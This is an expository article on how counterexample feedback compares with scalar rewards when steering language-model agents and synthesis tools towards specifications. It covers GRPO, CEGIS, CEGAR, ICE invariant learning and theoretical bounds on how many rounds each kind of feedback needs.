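# Counterexample feedback versus scalar reward for steering agents toward specifications

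## What is the difference between a counterexample and a reward?

Counterexample feedback corrects an automated system, such as a program synthesiser or a language model, by showing it a concrete case in which its work breaks a stated requirement. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that checks programs and hardware against exact statements of what they must do. Developers who train language models on checkable tasks mostly use a reward instead, a single number for each attempt. Either can steer an agent towards work that meets the requirement, but they differ in how much the agent can learn from one failure and so, possibly, in how reliably repeated correction succeeds.

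An agent proposes a *candidate*, which can be a program, plan, answer or policy. A *verifier* checks it against a *specification*, a checkable statement of what the candidate must satisfy, and returns feedback. The agent then proposes again. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop for language models. On attempt $t$, the model draws a candidate $y_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x, H_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the task and $H_{t-1}$ is the history of every earlier candidate and its feedback. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a candidate or the attempts run out. Experimenters can vary the feedback while keeping the rest of the loop fixed.

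Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the agent proposes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The program works on any list whose largest number is zero or more, but on a list of negative numbers it returns its starting value of 0. Suppose the verifier tests it on ten lists and it fails only on [-3, -1]. *Binary feedback* is only the verdict, here "fail". A *scalar reward* is a number that rates the candidate, here 9 of 10 tests passed. Binary feedback is the simplest scalar, with only two values. A *counterexample* is the failing case, here the input [-3, -1], the program's output of 0, and the correct answer of -1. *Rich feedback* is any feedback that contains more than a number, including counterexamples.

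A score of 9 out of 10 fits many different faults, even though it looks far more informative than "fail". Imagine a second program that starts correctly from the first number but never looks at the last one. If the other nine lists have their largest number somewhere before the end, this program also scores 9 out of 10 and fails on the same list, but it needs quite a different repair. The counterexamples distinguish the two programs because one returned 0 and the other returned -3. However, the score shows how close a program is overall, whereas a single counterexample doesn't show whether the program fails on a tenth of all lists or on most of them.

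Scalar rewards became standard partly for historical reasons. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives, and reinforcement learning algorithms needed feedback in that form. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing written feedback to a number discards most of its content, which made sense only when learners could not read. This objection does not refute the hypothesis, because a number may define success well and still be a poor guide to achieving it.

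On coding tasks, Yen and colleagues used the binary message "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." Their detailed version lists one or two of the failed tests, with the call, the expected output and the actual output for each. It ends with an instruction to fix the general logic and not hard-code the cases shown, because a counterexample does not identify the faulty line, and a program could satisfy it with a special exception for a case such as [-3, -1].

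A counterexample need not be an input. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked a language model to write functions that estimate how far each state of a planning puzzle is from the goal. A good function lets a simple search reach the goal by always moving to a state with a lower estimate. The usual counterexample is a state from which no move lowers the estimate, together with the estimates for that state and all its neighbours. Their method is based on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which proposes only candidates consistent with every counterexample so far. A related method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), uses false alarms to refine a simplified model of a system.

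### Reading the feedback or training on it

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that earlier work uses feedback with agents built on language models. The agent can read the feedback in its next prompt and try again, or a training algorithm can use the feedback to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Prompting is immediate, but its effect lasts only while the feedback stays in the model's context. It also depends on the model acting on what it reads. In coding experiments by Yen and colleagues, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the failed attempt, while Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code.

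Weight updates carry over to later tasks. The usual recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the number, and a common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and gives each one an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

(The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The weights then move in the direction

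$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token, or word fragment, of attempt $i$ and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The gradient term is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely. The update is a *policy gradient*, the "policy" being the model's way of choosing tokens.

If one of four attempts at the largest-number task passes, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.25. The passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75, and each failing one has -0.25. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the passing program and pushes down the probability of every token in the failing ones. In a failing program, the faulty line `best = 0` gets the same push as the correct loop beneath it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves as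 a theorem that when the reward comes only at the end, GRPO distinguishes good attempts from bad ones but does not identify which tokens within an attempt mattered. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, compares this to learning chess without a coach, where the player hears the result of each game but nothing about the moves. The useless pushes tend to average out over many groups of attempts, provided some attempts succeed.

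If all four programs start their maximum at 0, all four fail and every advantage is zero. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) notes that there is no update when a group succeeds or fails as a whole. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed does not help here, because each program passes nine of the ten tests, so the average is 0.9 and the advantages are again zero. The counterexample [-3, -1] would still be just as useful to an agent able to read it.

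*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman, Thinking Machines, 2025) argues that a scalar reward can provide only a limited amount of information per attempt. A policy-gradient update for one attempt is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction comes from the attempt itself, so any new information about the reward must come from the advantage. If the advantage has $B$ distinguishable values, an attempt provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits, or about one bit for pass or fail. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore provides at most 320,000 bits, less than even a very small add-on to the model could store in its weights. Schulman adds that the limit may hold only for policy-gradient methods.

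RLVR works well even though it provides only one bit of feedback per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, suggests that this is because the few bits in a reward concern exactly what the trainer wants, while most of the many bits in ordinary text prediction concern other things. A strong model that is already close to solving a task may need only a small correction, and the essay reports sizeable gains in as few as ten training steps. This is a good reason not to judge feedback by counting bits, but it is a weaker argument against counterexamples than it might seem, because the essay compares rewards with imitating text, and a counterexample is also about the task.

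Counterexamples and scores can both be used in a prompt or in training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses counterexamples in training. It gives the model the feedback on its own failed attempt, recomputes the probability the model assigns to each token, and trains the model towards those revised probabilities. A comparison between prompting with counterexamples and training on rewards would therefore change both the type of feedback and how it is used.

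### Error messages, critiques and worked solutions

Experiments on rich feedback often combine counterexamples with other kinds of help. An error message shows that a program crashed, and perhaps where. The faulty `largest` function never crashes, so it would produce no error message. A critique is a written diagnosis, for instance that the starting value is wrong when all the numbers are negative. A worked solution is a correct program, here one that starts from the first number in the list.

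Xu and colleagues rank similar kinds of feedback by how difficult learning remains with each, using a task in which the agent must find a hidden sequence of correct reasoning steps. Learning is hardest when the agent gets only a verdict on the whole sequence. Naming the first wrong step makes the task much easier, correcting that step makes it easier still, and showing the full sequence removes the need to search. Counterexamples do not fit neatly into this ranking. They identify an input on which the program fails, but not which line is wrong. A counterexample that includes the right answer is also a worked solution for that one input.

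A single message can contain more than one kind of feedback. One sample from Hübotter and colleagues reports a division by zero, its line number, and the input that triggered it, so it is both an error message and a counterexample. Before any training, their model solved 32.5% of coding problems when it could read this sort of output from its failed attempts, and 42.4% when it could read a correct solution from another of its own attempts, where one existed. If a study supplied both and credited "rich feedback" for the results, readers could not tell how much the counterexamples contributed.

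How useful a critique is depends on what the critic knows. On a set of specialist reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues measured what share of the requirements missed by a first answer were met by the best later answer. The share was 73.8% when critics could see the grading criteria and 36.8% when they could not, almost the same as the 36.5% for fresh attempts without feedback.

Feedback can also supply information missing from the task description. In 15 of the 100 coding tasks that Yen and colleagues started with, the hidden tests called a function whose name the prompt never gave, so the agent had to guess the name or learn it from a failed test. They excluded these tasks from their main coding comparisons. Including them would have made counterexamples look better at repairing mistakes than they are.

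The scalar feedback in a comparison can also contain more than a number. Pereira and colleagues tested their counterexamples against what they call a numeric score, but that feedback also named the puzzle that the program had failed to solve. The goal was different as well, because the score feedback was aimed at solving more puzzles instead of satisfying the formal property. The result is still informative about the two systems as wholes, but it can't isolate the effect of the counterexamples.

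### What "converges more reliably" can mean

The phrase can mean at least four things: the agent needs fewer rounds, is more likely to succeed at all, gets more consistent results across runs, or produces a final candidate that also works on cases nobody checked during the loop. The best feedback for one of these may not be the best for another.

An agent that solves more tasks early may solve fewer in the end, even over five attempts. In runs that Yen and colleagues report on 30 of the specialist tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had solved seven by its second attempt and Opus 4.7 had solved five. By the fifth attempt, Gemini 3 Flash had solved eight and Opus 4.7 had solved 15. The two models had different critics, so this is not a fair comparison between them. An agent's error count can also fall without the agent ever passing. In one of their runs, GPT-5.2 failed four requirements, then three, two,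 one and one, and never passed, because its last revision fixed the remaining fault but broke something that had worked.

When a model is allowed more attempts, retrying with feedback may work no better than sampling afresh without it. Hübotter and colleagues gave a small model nine very hard programming problems and up to 2,750 attempts at each. Retrying with earlier feedback in the prompt found a solution in 35.6% of runs, while sampling afresh found one in 41.5%. Nine problems are too few to rank the two methods, but feedback showed no clear advantage on them.

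Variation between runs gets less attention, partly because measuring it means running the whole experiment several times. Pereira and colleagues ran theirs three times, which gives only a rough idea of the spread. Their counterexample loop solved an average of 623 of 900 test puzzles, with a spread of about 7, and the version with the numeric score solved 573, with a spread of about 16.

A candidate can pass a verifier that checks only a sample of cases and still fail on unseen ones. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) had a model write regular expressions (patterns that define sets of strings) and, after each failure, showed it strings that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected. All 30 patterns passed the original tests, after 2.7 rounds on average. They then searched for further mistakes near the edges of each pattern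 and allowed up to two more repairs. Only 23 patterns passed this stage. The planning functions of Pereira and colleagues did better on unseen cases. In 2,700 attempts at new and mostly larger puzzles, the search got stuck only once, though many attempts ran out of time.

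## How do CEGIS and CEGAR learn from counterexamples?

CEGIS and CEGAR predate today's language models. In their original versions, one procedure proposes a candidate, another looks for a case where it fails, and both give exact answers. These conditions are close to ideal for counterexamples, so the two loops help show what the feedback can achieve and what an agent must be able to do to use it.

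Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues introduced CEGAR in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) to check hardware designs that were too large to examine state by state. CEGIS, which is simpler, appeared six years later in a tool for completing unfinished programs.

### Finding a candidate and then breaking it

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), let a programmer write a *sketch*, which is a program with holes in it. The programmer also supplies a slow but obviously correct version, which serves as the specification. One of their examples takes a binary word and marks the position of its rightmost 0, so that 10100111 becomes 00001000. The slow version checks the bits one at a time. The sketch describes a faster trick whose details the programmer may have forgotten:

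```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Each `??` is an unknown constant, `~` flips every bit, and `&` keeps a 1 only where both words have one. The tool fills the first `??` with 0 and the second with 1. A later paper, *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), reports that this takes less than a second for 32-bit words.

Trying every combination would take far too long, because two 32-bit constants allow $2^{64}$ candidates and each candidate has $2^{32}$ possible inputs. The tool has to answer this question:

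$$\exists c\ \forall x:\ S(x,c) = P(x)$$

Here $c$ stands for the values in the holes, $S$ is the sketch and $P$ is the specification. In words, is there a way to fill the holes so that the sketch matches the specification on every input? SAT solvers are general-purpose programs that find values that make a logical formula true, or prove that no such values exist. They handle "is there" questions well, but this one also contains "for every". Solar-Lezama and colleagues therefore split it into two queries that each ask only "is there":

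```
stored = [a random input]
repeat:
    find a candidate that is correct on every input in stored
        if there is none, report that the task has no solution
    find an input on which this candidate is wrong
        if there is none, return the candidate
    add that input to stored
```

The first query doesn't need the whole specification, because every stored input is a known value. The tool can compute the correct output for each input in advance and give the solver only a list of input-output pairs. The second query covers all inputs, but for a single fixed candidate. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) used the name CEGIS for a more general version that handles concurrent programs. "Inductive" in the name refers to generalising from examples.

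In a small example, the candidates are the 16 functions $f(x) = ax + b$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers from 0 to 3. The specification is that $f(x) = 2x + 1$ for every $x$. The loop starts with no stored inputs.

| Round | Stored inputs | Candidate $(a, b)$ | Counterexample | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0) | $x = 0$ gives 0, should be 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | (0, 1) | $x = 1$ gives 1, should be 3 | 1 |
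| 3 | 0, 1 | (2, 1) | none | accepted |

The first counterexample requires $f(0) = 1$, which forces $b = 1$ and leaves (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). It rules out 12 candidates, whereas a plain rejection of (0, 0) would have ruled out only one. The second counterexample requires $f(1) = 3$, so $a$ must be 2. Some counterexamples rule out more candidates than others. If the verifier had returned $x = 3$ in the first round, the requirement $3a + b = 7$ would have left only (2, 1).

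CEGIS doesn't use a measure of how good a candidate is overall, and in this task a pass rate could mislead. Suppose the verifier scored candidates on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The candidate (2, 0) has the right slope but is off by one everywhere, so it scores 0 out of 4. The candidate (3, 0) has both numbers wrong but scores 1 out of 4, because it is right at $x = 1$. Squared error would rank the two correctly, but someone has to choose a suitable score, whereas the counterexamples follow directly from the specification.

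The loop can also prove that a task is impossible. If the specification were $4x + 1$, the inputs 0 and 1 would require $b = 1$ and $a = 4$, but $a$ can't be more than 3. No candidate fits both inputs, so the first query fails and the loop stops.

CEGIS is practical only if a few inputs are enough to determine a correct program. Solar-Lezama states this as an empirical hypothesis and gives the example of removing an item from a linked list, in which each item points to its neighbours. The code might go wrong when the item is first, last or the only one in the list, but a program that handles these few special cases and the ordinary case probably handles everything. The faulty `largest` function also fits this pattern, since lists of negative numbers are its special case. The hypothesis fails for a lookup table whose entries are all unknown, because each input reveals just one entry.

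The final guarantee also depends on the verifier. Solar-Lezama's tool checks all inputs only up to a size limit that the user sets, and he notes that the same loop can run with a weaker verifier, such as an automatic test generator. A candidate that passes the weaker verifier isn't proven correct, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

### Checking whether an alarm is real

In CEGAR the system already exists, and the question is whether it meets its specification. *Model checking* answers this by exploring every state that the system can reach. The trouble is that each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so a chip with 500 one-bit memory cells could have up to $2^{500}$ of them. CEGAR works with a much smaller model instead and adds detail only where the model proves too crude. The method of Clarke and colleagues has four steps:

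1. Abstract the system by sorting its states into groups and treating each group as a single state. The model can move from one group to another if any real state in the first leads to any real state in the second.
2. Check the model for a run that breaks the specification. If there is none, the real system is safe as well, because grouping states can add runs but never removes any.
3. Replay the run on the real system. Start from the real initial states and, at each step, keep only the states that the system can reach and that lie in the next group. If some states survive to the end, the violation is real and the tool reports it.
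4. If no states survive, refine the model by splitting the group in which the replay got stuck, and go back to the second step.

A run that fails the replay is a *false counterexample*, called "spurious" in the CEGAR literature. It violates the specification in the model, but the real system never produces that run.

Suppose a counter $x$ starts at 1 and adds 2 at each step, and $x = 4$ is the error state. The counter takes only odd values, so it never reaches 4. Suppose also that the first model splits the positive numbers into two groups, one containing only 4 and the other containing the rest. The second group includes both the starting value, 1, and the number 2. Adding 2 to 2 gives 4, so the model contains a step from the starting group to the error, and the check reports this step as a violation. The replay starts at the counter's real value of 1 and moves to 3 instead of 4, so the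 counterexample is false.

The model produced a false alarm because it put 1 and 2 in the same group. The counter can be at 1 but never at 2, and only 2 leads to 4 in one step. Clarke and colleagues' refinement separates these two kinds of state, here by tracking whether $x$ is odd. The starting group now contains only odd numbers, adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, and 4 is even. The next check therefore finds no route to the error, which proves that the counter is safe however long it runs.

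A worse split would remove the alarm without solving the problem. If the refinement put 1 in a group of its own, the model would still contain a route to 4, from 1 through the group of remaining numbers to the error. Replaying that run would fail at 3. Giving 3 its own group would move the failure to 5, and so on without end. This resembles a program that special-cases the list [-3, -1], because each change fixes the reported case but not its cause. In the finite systems that Clarke and colleagues study, the splitting must eventually stop because every group contains at least one state. Ideally, they would use the split that adds the fewest groups, but they prove that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their tool uses a faster method that gives a good split, though not always the smallest.

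A counterexample in CEGAR can also be a run that never ends. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow, with the specification that it must always eventually turn red again. If the model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the real step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, and the model can stay in "go" forever. The real light can't do this, so the counterexample is spurious, and separating green from yellow removes it.

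Clarke and colleagues also applied CEGAR to a real chip design, a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 one-bit memory cells. Two other model checkers failed to handle it. CEGAR simplified 144 of the design's variables, needed three refinements, and found a previously unknown bug.

### Changing the candidate or changing the model

In CEGIS, a counterexample shows that the candidate is wrong, so the candidate changes while the specification and the verifier stay the same. CEGAR instead changes its simplified model of the system under test when a false counterexample shows that the model is too crude. The system itself stays the same throughout the loop. A real counterexample ends the CEGAR loop because the purpose of the search was to find one, and the repair is left to engineers.

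Solar-Lezama credits CEGAR as an influence on CEGIS and describes how CEGIS can be seen as a case of CEGAR. The stored inputs can be treated as a simplified model of the full set of inputs. A candidate that is right on the stored inputs but wrong elsewhere then resembles a false result from a crude model, and adding the new counterexample refines that model. On this view, CEGIS also improves how it judges candidates, because each stored input makes the first query stricter.

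CEGIS has no equivalent of the replay step and accepts every counterexample its verifier returns, so false counterexamples are more dangerous than in CEGAR. If a faulty verifier reported that $f(0)$ should be 0 in the task above, the loop would store that requirement, set $b$ to 0 in every later round, and never propose the correct answer (2, 1). An agent whose verifier tests it in a simplified simulation faces the same risk. CEGAR's remedy is to reproduce each failure on the real system before acting on it.

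### When one example cannot describe the failure

"$x$ is odd" is an *invariant* of the counter, a statement that is true when a loop starts and stays true after every pass through it. Invariants let us prove things about a loop without knowing how many times it will run. *ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014) describes finding them as the hardest aspect of program verification. It studies *learners*, procedures that propose invariants without looking at the program and rely entirely on the verifier's feedback.

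An invariant picks out a set of states, and the learner's candidate is a guess at that set. To prove that the counter never reaches 4, the set must meet three conditions: it contains the starting state 1, it does not contain the error state 4, and whenever it contains a number $x$, it also contains $x + 2$. If a candidate fails the first condition, the counterexample is a *positive* example, a state that the set must include, and if it fails the second, the counterexample is a *negative* example, a state that the set must exclude.

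A violation of the third condition is harder to report. Suppose the learner proposes "$x$ is odd or $x$ is 6". This set contains 1 and excludes 4, but it contains 6 and not 8. The learner could remove 6, which gives "$x$ is odd", or add 8, 10, and so on, which gives "$x$ is odd or at least 6". Both results are valid invariants. A single labelled example can't describe this failure without ruling out one of them, because labelling 6 as outside the invariant rules out the second, and labelling 8 as inside rules out the first.

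Many earlier tools picked one of the two labels arbitrarily. Garg and colleagues argue that this can keep the search from finishing or from finding the simplest invariants. Their method, ICE (examples, counterexamples and implications), adds a third kind of counterexample called an *implication*. The verifier returns the pair (6, 8) with the requirement that if the set contains 6, it must also contain 8. The learner then decides how to meet that requirement, for example by choosing the simpler formula. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (2015) shows that with all three kinds, a verifier can refute any wrong candidate.

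The problem arises with a program in the ICE paper that scans an array of 100 numbers with a 1 at some position $p$ between 25 and 74. The variable $i$ tracks the current position, and $j$ starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the program finds a 1. The learner might guess from runs with $p = 25$ that $j$ is 1 whenever $i$ is greater than 50. All the positive and negative examples agree with this guess, but it isn't an invariant. If $i$ were 50 and $j$ were still 0, one more pass could give $i = 51$ and $j = 0$, which violates the guess. The verifier returns these two states as an implication, and the tool eventually finds that $j$ is 1 whenever $i$ is greater than $p$, which is correct for every value of $p$.

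As ICE illustrates for agent feedback in general, a failing case may prove that something is wrong without showing which part should change. The verifier's choice of a single part to report as wrong is then a guess, and a bad guess can steer the agent away from a correct answer.

### Never proposing what a counterexample rules out

CEGIS and ICE both depend on a property that Garg and colleagues call *consistency*. Let $H$ be the set of states that the learner proposes, and let $E$, $C$ and $I$ be the positive examples, negative examples and implications stored so far. The learner is consistent if every proposal satisfies

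$$E \subseteq H, \qquad C \cap H = \emptyset, \qquad \text{and if } (x, y) \in I \text{ and } x \in H, \text{ then } y \in H$$

CEGIS never proposes a candidate that a stored counterexample rules out, because its first query accepts only candidates that are correct on every stored input. CEGAR is similar in that each refinement must eliminate the false counterexample that prompted it.

Consistency matters because every wrong candidate produces a counterexample that rules out at least that candidate. A consistent learner therefore never proposes the same wrong candidate twice, and it eventually finds a correct one if one exists and the candidate space is finite. In CEGIS the set of remaining candidates can only shrink, so later candidates stay correct on every stored input. In the GPT-5.2 run, by contrast, the last revision fixed one fault and broke something else.

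A learner can also stay consistent with binary feedback by keeping a list of rejected candidates and avoiding them. But a counterexample usually rules out other candidates that the learner has not tried. A learner that ignores its stored counterexamples wastes this extra information, however detailed it is.

Synthesis assumes that the examples are correct and looks for a candidate consistent with all of them, while ordinary machine learning usually expects noisy data and accepts some errors in return for good results on average. Jha and Seshia (2015) list this among the main differences between the two fields in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues had to change a standard decision tree algorithm for this reason when they adapted it to find invariants. A decision tree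 classifies a state through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether $x$ is at most 5. The standard algorithm often *prunes* the tree, cutting off branches so that it does not fit its training examples too closely, even if the smaller tree gets a few of them wrong. Garg and colleagues removed this step because they needed a tree that agreed with every counterexample.

Their experiments also show that a learner can fit every counterexample it has seen and still fail to find an invariant. They tried several ways of choosing the next question in the tree, and all of them produced trees that fitted every stored example and implication. One version ignored the implications when choosing questions, and its search did not converge even on simple programs. Because there are infinitely many possible invariants, a learner can keep fitting new counterexamples without ever finding the general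 rule, much like a refinement that isolates 1, then 3, then 5. With better ways of choosing questions, the method found invariants for all of the roughly 50 test programs.

Training on rewards does not produce a consistent learner either. A GRPO update can make a failed attempt less likely but does not rule it out, so the model can fail the same way the next time it sees the task.

### A language model as the learner

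When a language model reads counterexamples in its prompt, they affect which candidate it is likely to write next, but they don't guarantee that the candidate will be consistent with them. Yen and colleagues recorded exact copies of failed programs, which the first query of CEGIS could never produce.

This does not undermine the check at the end. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write access-control policies, the rules that determine who may do what in an application. A verifier compares each policy with a fixed target, which lists requests the policy must allow and sets limits on what it may allow. When a policy fails, the model receives any counterexample as a concrete request, along with an instruction to make the policy stricter, looser or broader. The verifier covers all possible requests, not just a sample, so a policy that passes meets the target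 no matter how the model arrived at it. The loop does not guarantee that the model will ever produce a passing policy, but it did so on all 221 tasks in the paper's benchmark.

Another approach is to give the language model only the part of the job that does not require consistency with the counterexamples. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find loop invariants. The language model suggests simple conditions that might be useful, such as a comparison between two variables. A separate search procedure combines these conditions into candidates that fit the stored counterexamples, and a solver checks them. If the model's suggestions are not enough, a decision-tree learner takes over and works from the same counterexamples. The model can therefore suggest useless or wrong conditions without making the candidates inconsistent with the counterexamples.

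LimICE found invariants for 349 of 367 programs with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic. With a small, 7-billion-parameter language model, it still solved 326 of the linear programs and 32 of the nonlinear ones. The small drop on linear programs is consistent with the search procedure accounting for much of the success. The larger drop on nonlinear programs suggests that good suggestions from the model matter more when the invariants are harder to guess.

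The method also avoids an ever-growing list of counterexamples, which Fan and colleagues say can slow the search or even make it fail. LimICE builds an invariant from several smaller statements joined by "and". Once one statement excludes a bad state, no later statement can let that state back in, so the tool can drop the counterexample from its list. It can also drop an implication once a statement excludes the first state of the pair. It has to keep every positive example, because any new statement might wrongly exclude one of those states.

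For agents that write whole programs, a simpler safeguard is to run each new candidate on the stored counterexamples and send it to the verifier only if it passes them all. The verifier then spends no time on candidates that earlier failures already rule out, but the filter does not help the model find a candidate that passes. The first query of CEGIS either finds such a candidate or proves that none exists, whereas when a language model keeps failing the filter, the task may be impossible or the model may just need more attempts.

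## How many rounds does each kind of feedback need?

A consistent learner always finds a correct candidate in a finite candidate space if there is one, but it may take a very long time, depending on how many candidates each rejection removes. Suppose only one of $N$ candidates is right. With binary feedback, each rejection removes only the candidate just proposed. In the worst case, the learner tries the right one last, after $N-1$ rejections. A learner that tries candidates in random order can expect about half as many. No order improves the worst case, because after any run of rejections, any untried candidate could still be the right one.

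A counterexample removes every candidate that errs on it. If $V$ is the set of candidates still in play, $x$ is the failing input and $y$ is the correct output, the new set is

$$V' = \{h \in V : h(x) = y\}$$

Suppose a program must flag every sensor reading at or above an unknown limit, which is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The learner proposes 512. If the true limit is lower, the counterexample is a reading below 512 that the program should have flagged, which rules out 512 and every higher limit. If the true limit is higher, the counterexample is a reading of 512 or more that the program should not have flagged, which rules out 512 and every lower limit. At most 512 candidates remain, whichever failing reading the verifier picks. If the learner keeps proposing the middle remaining candidate, each counterexample at least halves the number left, so ten are enough to find the limit. A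 learner told only that each proposal is wrong could need up to 1,023 rejections.

This depends on the learner proposing the middle. A learner that starts at 1 and moves up only as far as each counterexample requires is also consistent. But if the limit is 1,024 and the verifier always returns the lowest failing reading, this learner moves up by 1 each time and needs 1,023 counterexamples.

The halving trick works for any finite space if the learner may propose a majority vote, a program that gives each input the answer most of the remaining candidates give. A counterexample to the vote shows that the majority was wrong, so the learner can discard at least half of the remaining candidates and needs at most $\log_2 N$ counterexamples. But the vote may not be a sensible candidate itself. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example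 of learning a ranking. If the remaining candidates are ABC, BCA and CAB, most of them put A above B, B above C, and C above A, but no ranking can do all three.

### Counterexamples that remove only one candidate

Suppose the program must flag exactly one of 1,024 items, and the learner may propose only programs that flag one item. If the right item is number 300 and the learner guesses 7, its program makes two mistakes: it flags 7 and misses 300. If the verifier returns 300, the learner knows the answer. If it returns 7, the learner finds out only that 7 is wrong, which a plain rejection would also have shown. When the verifier always returns the learner's own guess, the learner can be wrong for 1,023 rounds, so these counterexamples are no more useful than plain rejections.

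The learner can avoid this by proposing a program that flags nothing. This program's only mistake is missing the right item, so the verifier has to return that item as the first and only counterexample needed. The empty program is also the majority vote, since 1,023 of the 1,024 candidates leave any given item unflagged. However, the learner has to submit a program it knows is wrong, which might be unacceptable if each proposal goes to a user.

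Random counterexamples also solve the problem. If the verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two mistakes, the learner sees the right item after two counterexamples on average. More generally, a learner that may propose only members of the candidate space can need a number of rounds proportional to $N$ in the worst case. Angluin and Dohrn (2017) proved in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that if the verifier draws its counterexamples at random from a known distribution, the expected number of rounds is at most $\log_2 N$ for every finite space.

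An argument by Braverman and colleagues shows why randomness helps so much. Suppose the learner proposes the remaining candidate that sides with the majority on the largest share of inputs. Compare it with the right candidate:

- Where the two agree, they side with the majority equally often.
- Since the proposal sides with the majority at least as often overall, it must also do so at least as often on the inputs where the two differ. Those inputs are the only possible counterexamples.
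- On any such input, at most one of the two can be in the majority. The right candidate is therefore in the majority on at most half of them, weighted by how likely the verifier is to draw each one.

A random counterexample therefore has at least a 50% chance of removing at least half of the candidates. This simple argument gives about $2\log_2 N$ rounds on average, twice Angluin and Dohrn's figure.

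Braverman and colleagues extend the result to any *symmetric* verifier, which would choose the same counterexample if the learner's candidate and the right one swapped places. A verifier that chooses at random is symmetric, and so is a test suite that runs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. With such a suite, a learner that knows the order can find the single item in one round by proposing item 1,024, the last one tested. The first failing test then identifies the right item. The theorem assumes that the learner knows how the verifier chooses, and Braverman and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an open problem.

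Their bound also replaces $\log_2 N$ with the *Littlestone dimension* $d$, which can be much smaller. This is the length of the longest series of inputs, each chosen based on the answers so far, on which two different answers remain possible at every step. It is 10 for the sensor limits but only 1 for the single item, because a "yes" on any item identifies it. The expected number of rounds against a symmetric verifier is at most proportional to $d$, and for every candidate space some symmetric verifier forces that many.

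Jha and Seshia prove that a synthesis loop needs at least as many examples as the *teaching dimension* of its candidate space, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest target. For the sensor, the teaching dimension is only 2, since a teacher who knows that the limit is 300 can show that 299 is not flagged and 300 is. Jha and Seshia also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard.

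The teaching dimension can be as large as $N-1$. If "none of them" were also a possible answer in the item task, there would be 1,025 candidates, and a teacher would have to show that all 1,024 items are unflagged to teach that answer. But a learner that proposed the empty program would finish at once, because the verifier would accept it. Jha and Seshia's bound therefore applies when the examples alone must identify the target, and a verifier that can confirm a correct guess may end the loop sooner.

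### Letting the learner ask questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L\* shows how much a learner gains if it can choose which cases to ask about. It learns *finite automata*, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and then accept or reject the string. The learner can submit a whole automaton and receive a counterexample if the automaton is wrong, as in CEGIS (an *equivalence query*). It can also pick a string and ask whether the target automaton accepts it (a *membership query*).

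L\* treats two beginnings of a string as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that separates them. Suppose the target accepts strings of the letter "a" whose length is a multiple of three. The learner finds from a few membership queries that the target accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "aa". It puts "a" and "aa" in one state and proposes an automaton that accepts only the empty string. The verifier returns "aaa". Adding an "a" to "aa" gives an accepted string, but adding one to "a" does not, so the two belong in different states. The learner splits them, much as CEGAR splits a group of states after a false alarm, and its next automaton is correct.

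Each counterexample adds at least one state, so a target with $n$ states needs at most $n-1$ counterexamples. An automaton with ten states and two symbols has about $10^{23}$ possible tables, yet nine counterexamples are enough. Most of the information comes from membership queries. The learner makes at most on the order of $kmn^2$ of these, where $k$ is the number of symbols and $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. *Query learning of derived $\omega$-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) recounts Angluin's 1990 proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these automata from counterexamples alone or from membership queries alone.

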